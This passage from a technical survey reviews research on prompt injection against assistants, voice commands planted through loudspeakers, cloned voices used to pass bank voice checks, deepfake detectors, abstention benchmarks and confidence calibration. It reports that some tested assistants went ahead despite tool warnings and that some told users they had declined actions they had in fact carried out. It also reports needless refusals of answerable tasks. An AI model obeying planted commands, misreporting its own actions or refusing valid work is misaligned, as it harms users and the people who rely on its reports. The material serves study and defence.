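Other recent results vary widely. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a fall in the success rate of browser injections under repeated attempts, from 49.36% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. But in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted content in what appear to be legal tasks succeeded in 58.1% of cases against GPT-5.4, 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks that changed the recipient of a confidential email succeeded in up to 88.2% of cases against GPT-5.2.

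These figures are hard to compare because the tasks and attackers differ. The competition also divided successes by all attempts, including the participants' early experiments, which lowers the rate. A developer can't use any one of these figures to estimate the risk for their own assistant.

An attack can also worsen an assistant's performance without taking control of the assistant. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but its score for completing the user's task dropped from 75.0% to 52.6%.

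### Speech played in the background

Voice assistants often obey bystanders by accident, and an attacker can exploit the same weakness by playing a command through a loudspeaker. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 assistants with 2,160 recordings in which a planted command overlapped with the user's speech. Gemini 3 Pro followed the planted command in 69.1% of cases on average. Volunteers found some commands hard to notice or understand, so a user beside the phone might not realise what had happened. The tools were simulated, and the researchers caution that a real product might not carry out the same actions.

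*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that models obeyed spoken commands much less often, but under conditions that were easier for the models. It took planted commands from a fixed set of texts and converted them to audio. GPT-Audio mini obeyed 27.3% of them as text and 1.3% as speech, while Qwen3.5 Omni Plus obeyed 50.5% as text and 15.8% as speech. Nobody had adapted these commands for audio, so the result doesn't mean that speech is a safe channel.

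Liu, Li and colleagues also built a defence that separates overlapping sounds and checks whether the instructions come from a consistent speaker. It detected attacks with up to 96% accuracy and didn't need a stored sample of the user's voice. However, it raised more false alarms when many people were talking, as often happens around a kitchen speaker or a phone on a train.

### Cloned and replayed voices

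A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, while a replayed voice is a recording of the real person. An attacker can use either one for the false-fact route. The request itself may be ordinary, such as moving 500 pounds to another account, but the assistant wrongly believes that the account holder is making it.

Speaker verification compares a caller's voice with a stored sample. This can stop a stranger who uses their own voice, but a good clone or recording sounds like the account holder. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that these systems are vulnerable to voice spoofing and so can't serve as a robust security boundary. Even so, *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) proposes matching a caller's pitch and tone in the background so that the bank no longer needs explicit security checks. If the bank relied on the match alone, no other check would stop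 a successful clone.

A security test can also miss this problem. *Aegis* (2026), a test of voice agents for banks, records an authentication bypass when an agent reveals protected information or takes a protected action without valid authentication. If a cloned voice has passed the voice check, the system's records may show a valid login, so the test might not count the theft as a bypass.

VoiceAgentBench's safety tests cover a different threat, in which the user openly asks for something harmful. Jain and colleagues used 256 spoken requests in English and 480 in Indian languages, in categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The table shows how often each system refused.

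| System | English | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Gemma 3 27B | 59.6% | 38.2% |
| Whisper and Qwen3 8B | 56.0% | 46.5% |
| KimiAudio 7B | 51.8% | 2.7% |
| Whisper and Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 19.7% | 4.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.5% | 15.3% |

All the systems had explicit instructions to refuse harmful requests. In a smaller test without those instructions, refusal rates for the cascades with Gemma and Llama fell to about a quarter of their previous level. These are all open models, so the rates may not apply to commercial assistants. Better refusals also wouldn't stop an assistant from making an ordinary bank transfer requested by a cloned voice, because the words of the request aren't harmful.

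### Detecting synthetic speech

Some detectors look for traces that speech software leaves in the sound. Researchers often report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the setting where the share of real voices it flags as fake equals the share of fake voices it misses. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 4.8% on the test portion of In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech from outside the laboratory.

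Even that rate would cause problems for a bank. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 callers use a cloned voice. At 4.8%, the detector would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 480 genuine customers, so only about one in fifty flagged calls would be fraudulent. The bank could reasonably ask flagged callers for more identification, but it couldn't treat the flag as proof of fraud.

Detectors may perform worse on live calls. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) explains that detectors often learn the quirks of laboratory recordings and then fail on real-world fakes. It adds that the main test collections contain no speech from some of the latest generators, and that most detectors expect a complete recording, whereas a voice assistant has to respond during the call. Phone calls also often have noise and lossy compression, and according to *Adaptive Compression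 and Targeted Perturbation* (2026), either can erase the faint high-frequency traces that some detectors may depend on.

*DeepFense* (El Kheir, Das and colleagues, 2026) found severe biases in high-performing detectors related to audio quality, speaker gender and language, so a low average error rate could hide a much higher rate for one group of callers. A detector that looks only for signs of synthesis may also miss a replayed recording, because it contains real human speech. Asking the caller to repeat a new phrase makes an old recording less useful, but a voice clone may be able to say the phrase.

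### Signed records of a file's origin

An origin record documents where a file came from. A camera or program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Other software can then check which key signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. C2PA is an open standard for such records.

A file with a valid digital signature can still contain false information. For example, a camera can correctly sign a genuine photograph of a forged invoice. The signature rules out later changes to the photograph, but the account number on the invoice could still be the fraudster's.

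A missing origin record doesn't prove that a file is forged. Many cameras and programs don't create these records, and taking a screenshot or sending a file through a messaging service can remove them. Suppose 95% of honest invoice photographs and 99% of forged ones have no record. A missing record then multiplies the odds of forgery by 99/95, or about 1.04, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1.04 to 1,000. An assistant that rejected every photograph without a record would reject 95% of the honest ones.

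The application also has to check the record, because the model may not receive it. For the plumber's invoice, a signature from the plumber's billing software would be more useful than one from the user's camera, as long as the application already knew which key belonged to the plumber.

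## Whether models notice missing, unclear or contradictory evidence

An assistant can ask for a sharper photograph or consult a second source only if it notices that its evidence is weak. It can err by paying 1,530 pounds when the plumber's total is unreadable, or by declining to pay when the total is clear, which leaves the user to make the transfer by hand. A test therefore has to include cases with clear evidence as well as cases with weak evidence. If all the evidence were weak, an assistant that declined every request would get a perfect score, just as one that always called a tool would do well on the half of When2Call that needs tools.

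### Answerable questions made unanswerable

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) present MM-AQA, a test of 2,079 questions about images and documents. They started with questions that had known answers and altered some so that nobody could reliably answer them from the evidence provided. The test has 1,137 answerable questions and 942 unanswerable ones. Of these, 553 come from MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with pictures, and 1,526 come from MMLongBench-Doc, a collection of questions about long documents.

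There were 22 kinds of alteration. Software first classified each question by the information it depended on, so that the alteration would remove or spoil that information. For questions that depended on a picture, the software covered most of the picture with black rectangles, cropped out half of it, or blurred or darkened it. For others, a language model rewrote the question, for example to ask about something the picture doesn't show or to allow two methods of calculation with different results. For questions about documents, the software hid pages, erased or changed numbers, merged table columns, added a note that contradicted the document, or changed the question to ask about a year the document doesn't cover.

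Two vision models then checked whether each altered question was unanswerable. These models came from the same families as some of the models in the test, which could bias the selection, so three people also reviewed a sample. The reviewers agreed with 98% of the "unanswerable" labels.

Madhusudhan and colleagues report two main scores:

Answer accuracy = right answers ÷ answerable questions

Abstention accuracy = correct abstentions ÷ unanswerable questions

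They tested each model in several ways. The plain prompt asked for an answer and didn't mention that the model could decline. A stern prompt warned that mistakes could do extreme harm, claimed that the prompt's author would be imprisoned and fined for them, and told the model to say "I Don't Know" if it was unsure. In a third set-up, a second agent received the evidence and the proposed answer, and either approved the answer or replaced it with "I Don't Know". The table shows this third set-up with the plain prompt.

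| Model and set-up | MMMU, right answers | MMMU, correct abstentions | Documents, right answers | Documents, correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain | 60.7% | 1.2% | 67.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, stern | 59.7% | 41.7% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, second agent | 38.2% | 82.9% | 46.2% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5, plain | 68.3% | 4.9% | 62.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5, stern | 61.8% | 37.2% | 61.2% | 53.5% |
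| GPT-5, second agent | 53.6% | 61.7% | 55.8% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, plain | 50.0% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, stern | 47.3% | 18.2% | 59.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, second agent | 36.0% | 56.2% | 45.0% | 64.4% |

With the plain prompt, the models almost never declined on the MMMU questions. The stern instruction improved this a great deal and lowered answer accuracy by at most 6.5 points. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the models can detect their uncertainty to some extent but don't normally act on it. The stern text differs from the plain prompt in several ways, though, so the improvement may come from the permission to say "I Don't Know" rather than from the threats.

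### What the second agent cost

The second agent produced far more abstentions, but Claude's answer accuracy on the MMMU questions dropped by 22.5 points. This drop makes the second agent look worse than it was, because the score counts an abstention on an answerable question as a wrong answer. The published percentages also include each set-up's overall abstention rate, so readers can work out approximate counts for Claude on the 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable MMMU questions.

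| Set-up | Right answers | Wrong answers, answerable | Needless abstentions | Correct abstentions | Answers to unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 182 | 118 | 0 | 3 | 250 |
| Stern | 179 | 107 | 14 | 105 | 148 |
| Second agent | 115 | 35 | 150 | 210 | 43 |

With Claude, the second agent blocked half of the answerable questions, but Claude would have got many of those wrong anyway. Across all 553 questions, unsound answers fell from 368 to 78 and right answers fell from 182 to 115. GPT-5's second agent intervened less, reducing unsound answers from about 332 to 170 and right answers from 205 to 161.

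To combine the two kinds of failure in one number, Madhusudhan and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*R* × *C* − *W* × *D*) / √((*R* + *W*)(*R* + *D*)(*C* + *W*)(*C* + *D*))

*R* is the number of right answers, *C* the number of correct abstentions and *D* the number of needless ones. *W* is the number of wrong answers to answerable questions plus all answers to unanswerable ones. A perfect system scores 1, and one that abstains at random scores about 0. The counts above give Claude a score of about 0.05 with the plain prompt, 0.25 with the stern instruction and 0.17 with the second agent.

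The stern instruction scores better than the second agent on this measure, but the measure doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does. The stern instruction would probably be better for a quiz app, because it keeps 179 right answers. A company that sends payments might prefer the second agent, which lets through less than a third as many unsound answers.

The second agent was cautious partly because it had been instructed that wrongly approving an answer was worse than abstaining. Letting the two agents discuss an answer for up to three rounds did not consistently improve the results.

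A cheaper method had the best result on the MMMU questions, with an MCC of 0.33. The prompt told Claude to work out which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer. Claude got 64.3% of the answerable questions right and abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable ones. On the documents, the same prompt raised correct abstentions to 82.8% but lowered right answers from 67.3% to 46.4%, so a developer would have to test it on the kind of material the assistant will receive.

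Madhusudhan and colleagues estimate that human experts would score about 0.83 across both parts of MM-AQA, compared with 0.34 for the best system. They derived the human figure from other benchmarks rather than by testing people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Which defects models notice

To see which alterations were hardest to notice, Madhusudhan and colleagues looked at Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the stern instruction and step-by-step reasoning.

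| Alteration | Questions | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| **MMMU** | | |
| Question rewritten to need unavailable information | 65 | 78.5% |
| Question given several valid readings | 48 | 45.8% |
| Picture blurred, darkened or barred | 60 | 43.3% |
| Parts of the picture covered or cropped away | 80 | 26.2% |
| **Documents** | | |
| Evidence hidden or erased | 354 | 86.4% |
| Numbers or tables corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
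| Question moved outside the document's scope | 54 | 64.8% |
| Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

In the documents, Claude usually noticed when evidence was absent. When a note contradicted the document, Claude more often tried to reconcile the two and gave an answer. With pictures, however, it did worst when much of the picture was missing. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how obvious the gap is. A hidden page leaves an obvious gap in a document, but a partly covered diagram still has visible pieces, and the question still seems answerable. An assistant might therefore stop at a blank invoice but process one that is missing its bottom corner.

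The contradiction test may count some reasonable answers as failures. The original document was still intact and correct, so a sensible reader might ignore the conflicting note and give the document's figure. For a payment, however, the assistant should at least mention the note. Results for the smaller categories are also imprecise, with standard errors of 5 to 7 points.

Artificially altering an image can reveal that a question about it is unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points to TUBench, a benchmark that makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A simple classifier given only the images identified the unanswerable items with over 99% accuracy. MM-AQA's black rectangles could offer a similar clue, although Claude's low scores on covered pictures suggest that Claude seldom used this clue. Real users' photographs contain no such marks, so an assistant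 has to use the question to work out what is missing.

### Why models answer without looking

*MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from questions about images and reports that most models still answered with high confidence 90–100% of the time. The stern instruction may explain why Claude did much better on hidden document evidence, scoring 86.4%. With the plain prompt, it scored 17.0% on the documents as a whole.

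Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to the way developers train the models. Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the right answer. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their average penalties is:

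*L*(ignores image) − *L*(uses image) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The right-hand side measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If most answers can be guessed from the question alone, this quantity is small, and training does little to teach a model to use the image. For 46.1% of the questions in Ahmed and colleagues' own collection, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so a model never learns to decline when it receives one.

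Ahmed and colleagues added such examples to the training data, pairing each question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. They first taught the model to match questions with the right images, then trained it to decline in the last three cases. They applied this method to ten models, repeating it on some with different random starting points. The models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the questions with invalid images before training, and to between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards.

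After the training, blank images no longer caused any unsupported answers. Most of the remaining unsupported answers involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another customer's invoice in place of the plumber's, which is probably also the most likely mix-up in an office. The training also made the model needlessly decline to answer on some valid images, and how often was hard to predict. Across four runs with the same model, the share ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images.

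### Instructions that make models decline

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 now have several successors. Newer work on images has mostly used small open models, which researchers can retrain and inspect. It therefore shows how training and wording affect abstention, but not how often the latest commercial assistants abstain.

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three such models in October 2026 on 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images. They told the models to refuse if the image held too little evidence, placing this instruction either before or after the question. They also tested the models after extra training. The table shows how often each model declined.

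| Model | No instruction | Instruction before question | Instruction after question | Supervised fine-tuning, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 87.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 57.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 79.9% | 94.9% |

Moving the instruction after the question made the two InternVL models decline less often and the Qwen model decline more often. The best prompt for one model may therefore not suit another. These totals don't show how many individual replies changed. Across all the instructions in the study, 13.7–23.6% of replies switched from an answer to a refusal, or the reverse, when the instruction moved from before the question to after it.

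An instruction can also make a model refuse more often without helping it recognise weak evidence. Suresh and colleagues tried a vague instruction to refuse anything that "should not be answered", which raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate to 55.3%, compared with 40.9% for the instruction about evidence. An instruction about harmful requests had much less effect, so the models responded to what the instructions meant and not only to their presence.

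Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good replies, had the largest effect. But the trained models sometimes refused and answered in the same reply. These mixed replies made up as much as 30.8% of InternVL3-2B's output after fine-tuning and 33.2% after ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Software that extracts the amount from a reply such as "The total is illegible, but it appears to be 1,580" would get 1,580 without the warning that a careful reader would notice.

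The study provides little evidence about needless refusals. It checked for them only by asking each retrained model to explain what was in each of the 176 images, and none refused. Explaining what is in an image is much easier than reading a clear total from a crowded invoice. Also, about a third of the 900 questions were subjective or philosophical, so a better photograph would not make them answerable.

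### Recordings that don't contain the answer

Speech models have the same problem. Using *AQUA-Bench*, a test that contains no speech, Kuan and Lee (2026) found that audio models that do very well on answerable questions often struggle when the right option is missing or the question doesn't fit the recording. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people reading short passages aloud, with 141 questions that the passages answer and 235 that they don't.

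In one study, the speech-native model Qwen2-Audio answered 94.0% of the unanswerable questions when given a plain prompt, and a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B answered 87.2%. Adding a sentence that allowed the models to say they didn't know reduced these rates to 69.8% and 67.7%. The cascade also declined to answer 11.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 0.7% for Qwen2-Audio.

The cascade had done very well in an earlier version of the test, which used synthetic speech. To find out why, Nesterenko and colleagues asked the same questions about synthetic and human recordings of the same passages. The cascade answered 11.1% of the unanswerable questions when the recordings were synthetic and 65.9% when they were human. Qwen2-Audio's rate didn't change reliably. Whisper made more mistakes with human voices, for example writing "Ontario" for "Monterey". A transcript with such mistakes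 still reads smoothly, which may be why the language model didn't detect the errors. Many of the voice tests in earlier sections also used synthetic speech, so they may overstate how well cascades detect missing evidence. Both systems tested here are small and fairly old, though.

### Video, sound and text that disagree

In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (March 2026) tested what happens when video, audio and text contradict each other. They chose 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar, that people could recognise about equally well from a video, a sound clip or a written description. They replaced one, two or all three of these inputs with material about other subjects. They used 255 questions, eight combinations of inputs, and both real and synthetic media, for a total of 4,080 items. Each question had four possible answers and an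 option to abstain.

Human judges almost never abstained when one of the three inputs was still genuine, but abstained on about 98% of items when all three were unrelated. The models were less sensitive to this difference. On the synthetic half, Gemini 2.5 abstained on 20.0% of items with two inputs replaced and 59.6% with all three replaced. Gemini 2.0 abstained more often in both cases, at 43.8% and 81.4%, so it recognized more of the unsolvable items but also abstained on many that people could solve. VideoLLaMA2 abstained on only 5.0% and 14.9%.

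The high human baseline on items where two of the three inputs were replaced probably depends on the multiple-choice format. If the video shows a dog, the sound is thunder and the text describes a guitar, a list of answers about guitars shows that the text is the input to trust. Without answer options, the accuracy of two Qwen models on such items fell by more than 60 points. An assistant that finds different amounts in an invoice, an email and a spoken request has no answer options to guide it, so it has good reason to stop.

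The ten models also relied much more on text than on video or sound. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, replacing only the video lowered it by 6.1 points, and replacing only the sound made almost no difference. Part of this preference could be justified, because the written descriptions may have contained more information than the other inputs. But an assistant with the same preference would tend to believe an old email quoting 1,530 pounds over a photograph showing 1,580. Al Nazi and colleagues found that models rarely checked whether their inputs agreed.

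### When the request is typed

Weak evidence also causes trouble when the assistant has only text to work with. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* that voice assistants have become better at hearing than at deciding what to do. They cite as evidence a test of 17 models on typed requests, in which the best scored 59.5%.

That figure comes from *AgentAbstain*, which has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one task of each pair, the assistant should do what the user asks. The other task differs only by a change that makes it wrong to act, so the assistant should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the altered version, the file's own record gives the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025.

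An assistant gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* succeeds on a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. Latif and colleagues write that no constant policy can exceed 50%, which is true when each task is scored separately.

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both tasks of a pair correct |
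|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two leading models, Gemini and Claude, are statistically tied, but in an office Gemini would finish more of the legitimate jobs and Claude would stop more of the mistaken ones. Later Claude and Gemini models got better at abstaining, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at abstaining.

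Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem, with an average paired score of 28%. Models scored highest, at 67%, on problems where they lacked a suitable tool. Similarly, in MM-AQA, Claude handled hidden document evidence much better than contradictions.

*AgentAbstain* also shows that assistants can receive a warning and still go ahead. Some problems came to light only after the assistant had started using its tools. In 74% of the failures of this kind, a tool had returned the relevant warning before the assistant went ahead. The models were no more cautious when a task would change data than when it only required a report. Three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

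In 2.6% of the runs where it should have abstained, the assistant acted and then told the user that it had declined. These cases are especially harmful because a user who is told that a payment has not gone out has no reason to check the account. In another 17.8%, the assistant did nothing harmful but didn't clearly tell the user that it had stopped or why.

Each model attempted each task only once. Language models wrote the tasks and judged the replies, though human reviewers rated 94–98% of a sample of the tasks as well designed. Latif and colleagues give reasons to expect worse results with speech, where an assistant must also handle bystanders and misheard words.

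### Two readings of one invoice

When two sources disagree, a calculation can show how much doubt should remain. Suppose a photo reader that is right 90% of the time reads the total on a plumber's invoice as 1,580. The user also reads the total aloud, and a speech recogniser that is right 80% of the time returns 1,530. Assume that the total must be one of these amounts, that both were equally likely beforehand, and that the two systems err independently.

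If the true total is 1,580, the photo reader is right and the recogniser is wrong. The probability of this combination is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the true total is 1,530, the photo reader is wrong and the recogniser is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Therefore:

*P*(1,580) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69

If both sources had returned 1,580, the probability that this amount was correct would be 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02) = 0.97. An assistant that always trusts its more reliable source would pick 1,580 in both cases, but it would be wrong nearly one time in three when the sources disagree. It should then report both amounts to the user, and a later section covers how to ask.

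Earlier information can reverse the result. If the plumber's quote made 1,530 nine times as likely as 1,580 beforehand, as in the blurred-digit example, the probability of 1,580 falls from 0.69 to 0.20. This calculation is valid only if neither system has already used the quote, because otherwise the same evidence counts twice.

The assumption of independent errors matters just as much. Let *b* be the probability that both systems are wrong about the same invoice. If their errors are independent, *b* is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the systems share a cause of error, *b* can be as high as 0.10 without changing either system's accuracy. The probability that 1,580 is correct is (0.7 + *b*) / (0.7 + 2*b*) when both systems return 1,580, and (0.2 − *b*) / (0.3 − 2*b*) when only the photo reader does.

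| Probability that both are wrong | *P*(1,580) if both return 1,580 | *P*(1,580) if only the photo reader does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (independent) | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 (fully shared) | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the recogniser is wrong every time the photo reader is wrong. When the two agree, their answer is no more likely to be right than the photo reader's alone, which is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the photo reader is always right, because it is never wrong alone. A developer who measures only that one system is right 90% of the time and the other 80% can't tell which row applies. To find out, the developer would have to run both on the same invoices and count how often they fail together.

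Shared errors can easily arise here. The user may read the total from the blurred photograph on the phone instead of the paper invoice, or the plumber's old quote may bias both systems towards 1,530. Asking one model twice is riskier still. Nesterenko and colleagues sampled ten replies from Qwen2-Audio to each unanswerable question, and all ten had the same outcome for 92% of the questions, usually an invented answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each MMMU question ten times and abstain if no answer won a majority. It abstained on only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions, and its MCC was −0.11, slightly worse than abstaining at random. A copy of the invoice from the plumber's own billing system would be a much better second source, because a blurred photograph can't affect it.

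## Confidence scores, from one reading to a whole task

The calculation with two readings of one invoice used average accuracies, such as 90% for a photo reader. An average can't show whether the reader got a particular blurred total wrong. To judge that, an assistant needs a confidence score, a number attached to a single reading. The score can come from a speech recogniser, from the probabilities a model assigns to its own output, from agreement among repeated answers, or from asking the model how sure it is.

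### Measuring a confidence score

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the readings are right. For every value *p*:

*P*(right | score = *p*) = *p*

Suppose a system reads the totals from photos of ten invoices and gets eight right. A developer compares two ways of assigning confidence scores to these readings. The first gives every reading 0.8. The second gives 0.9 to six readings, all of them right, and 0.6 to the other four, two of which are right.

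The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups readings with similar scores into bins and averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of readings in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |share right in bin *b* − average score in bin *b*|

The constant score has one bin and no gap, so its ECE is 0. The varied score has a gap of 0.1 in each of its two bins, so its ECE is 0.1.

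The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right reading and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better. The constant score gets (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, and the varied score gets (6 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.11.

Two other measures depend only on how the scores rank the readings. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The risk–coverage curve shows how risk changes with coverage when the assistant accepts only its highest-scoring readings. Coverage is the share of readings it accepts, and risk is the share of accepted readings that are wrong.

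| Measure | Constant score | Varied score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Risk at 60% coverage | 20% on average | 0% |
| Risk at 100% coverage | 20% | 20% |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't show which two readings are wrong. Lin, Lan and colleagues make the same point in their survey of uncertainty in AI agents. The varied score has a worse ECE, but a company could use it to pay six invoices automatically and have a person check the other four.

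ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If one bin covered all scores from 0.5 to 1.0, the varied score would average 0.78 against an accuracy of 0.80, so its ECE would fall from 0.10 to 0.02.

### Word scores from a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser such as Whisper calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and software can use the chosen token's probability as its confidence score. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested these scores by adding speech-like noise to 400 sentences. They counted a token as overconfident if it was wrong but scored at least 0.7.

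Of all tokens, 5.0% were overconfident when the speech was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise, and 11.1% were when the noise was 5 to 18 decibels louder than the speech. An assistant that trusted every word with a confidence score above 0.7 would have accepted all of these errors.

Huo and colleagues then trained a small add-on to find tokens that were probably overconfident and lower their scores. In the heavy noise, this reduced overconfident tokens to 6.6% and brought the scores closer to the true accuracy on average, cutting the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036. But the scores were hardly better for separating right tokens from wrong ones, as the equal error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

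A speech recogniser can also be trained to score a finished transcript. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, fine-tuned Whisper to take a recording and its transcript and output a confidence score for each word. Even the smallest version beat a strong purpose-built scorer on eight datasets unlike its training data.

However, word scores apply only to words in the transcript. If the recogniser drops "not" from "Pay this, but not before Friday", the missing word gets no score, and the remaining words may all score highly. The noise test also left out obvious cases of invented text, so its error rates don't cover sentences that nobody spoke.

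### Token probabilities from image models

Models that read images also assign a probability to each token they write. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared these probabilities with the models' stated confidence. Two models, each with about 2 billion parameters, identified the food in 100 photographs by choosing from four options. Software then degraded the photographs in six ways, at three strengths each. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B.

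| Photographs | Right answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderately dark | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severely dark | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. On the severely dark photographs it was 0.87, but the model was right only 22% of the time, so the ECE was 0.65, the difference between 0.87 and 0.22. When stated confidence barely changes, the ECE therefore depends mostly on how hard the pictures are.

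Token probability did much better until the pictures became very dark, but the evidence for this comes from few mistakes. The model made only one mistake on the clean photographs, so the 0.92 shows only how that one wrong answer ranked. The next three rows are based on 7 to 13 mistakes each. Token probability did better in all three, which makes its advantage plausible, but the exact values are too imprecise to mean much. The other model, SmolVLM, had weaker token scores and rarely stated its confidence in a usable form.

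Neither score was much use on the severely dark photographs, where the model made 78 mistakes. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of the image before the model sees it. Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't solve the problem. A correction fitted to clean photographs reduced the ECE in most conditions, but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in the darkest ones.

Averaging token probabilities can also hide a doubtful digit. Suppose a model writes "1,580" one character at a time, giving the 8 a probability of 0.55 and the other four characters 0.99 each. The average is 0.90, which looks safe, even though the payment depends on the 8. The lowest probability, 0.55, is a better warning.

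Even the lowest probability can mislead, because it also reflects the model's expectations, such as those from the plumber's old quote. Some commercial models also don't give developers these probabilities.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can instead ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this after grouping answers that mean the same thing, so "1,580 pounds" and "£1,580.00" count as one answer. If *pⱼ* is the share of answers in group *j*, then:

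Semantic entropy = −Σ *pⱼ* log₂ *pⱼ*

If seven answers are 1,580 and three are 1,530, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Ten identical answers give 0 bits, even if they are all wrong. This is why repeating the question caught so few problems in the earlier tests with Qwen2-Audio and Claude, where the models tended to give the same unsupported answer each time.

Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, compared two kinds of confidence score, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers, in four open audio models on five benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the first token had an average AUROC of 0.740, versus 0.708 for agreement among ten answers, and needed no extra calls to the model.

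*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026), an earlier study, seems to contradict this. It found that agreement in meaning generally beat token-based scores on audio benchmarks. But its token-based scores covered entire replies, including tokens that only affected the wording. Grace and Wang told the models to begin with the letter of their answer, so the first token gave their choice. The two results are compatible if a probability is most useful at the token where the model chooses its answer.

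When Grace and Wang removed the answer options, average accuracy on four of the benchmarks fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. Semantic entropy, which required ten extra answers, then had an AUROC of 0.697. The entropy of the most uncertain token in the first answer did almost as well, at 0.694.

They also tested how missing evidence affects the scores. Removing the question lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points and the AUROC of the first-token probability by 0.010, probably because the answer options often revealed the question. Removing the audio lowered accuracy by 17.8 points and the AUROC by 0.108. The models became somewhat less certain on average, but their scores were worse at identifying wrong answers, so, as with the dark photographs, the scores were least useful when the evidence was weakest.

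### Asking the model how sure it is

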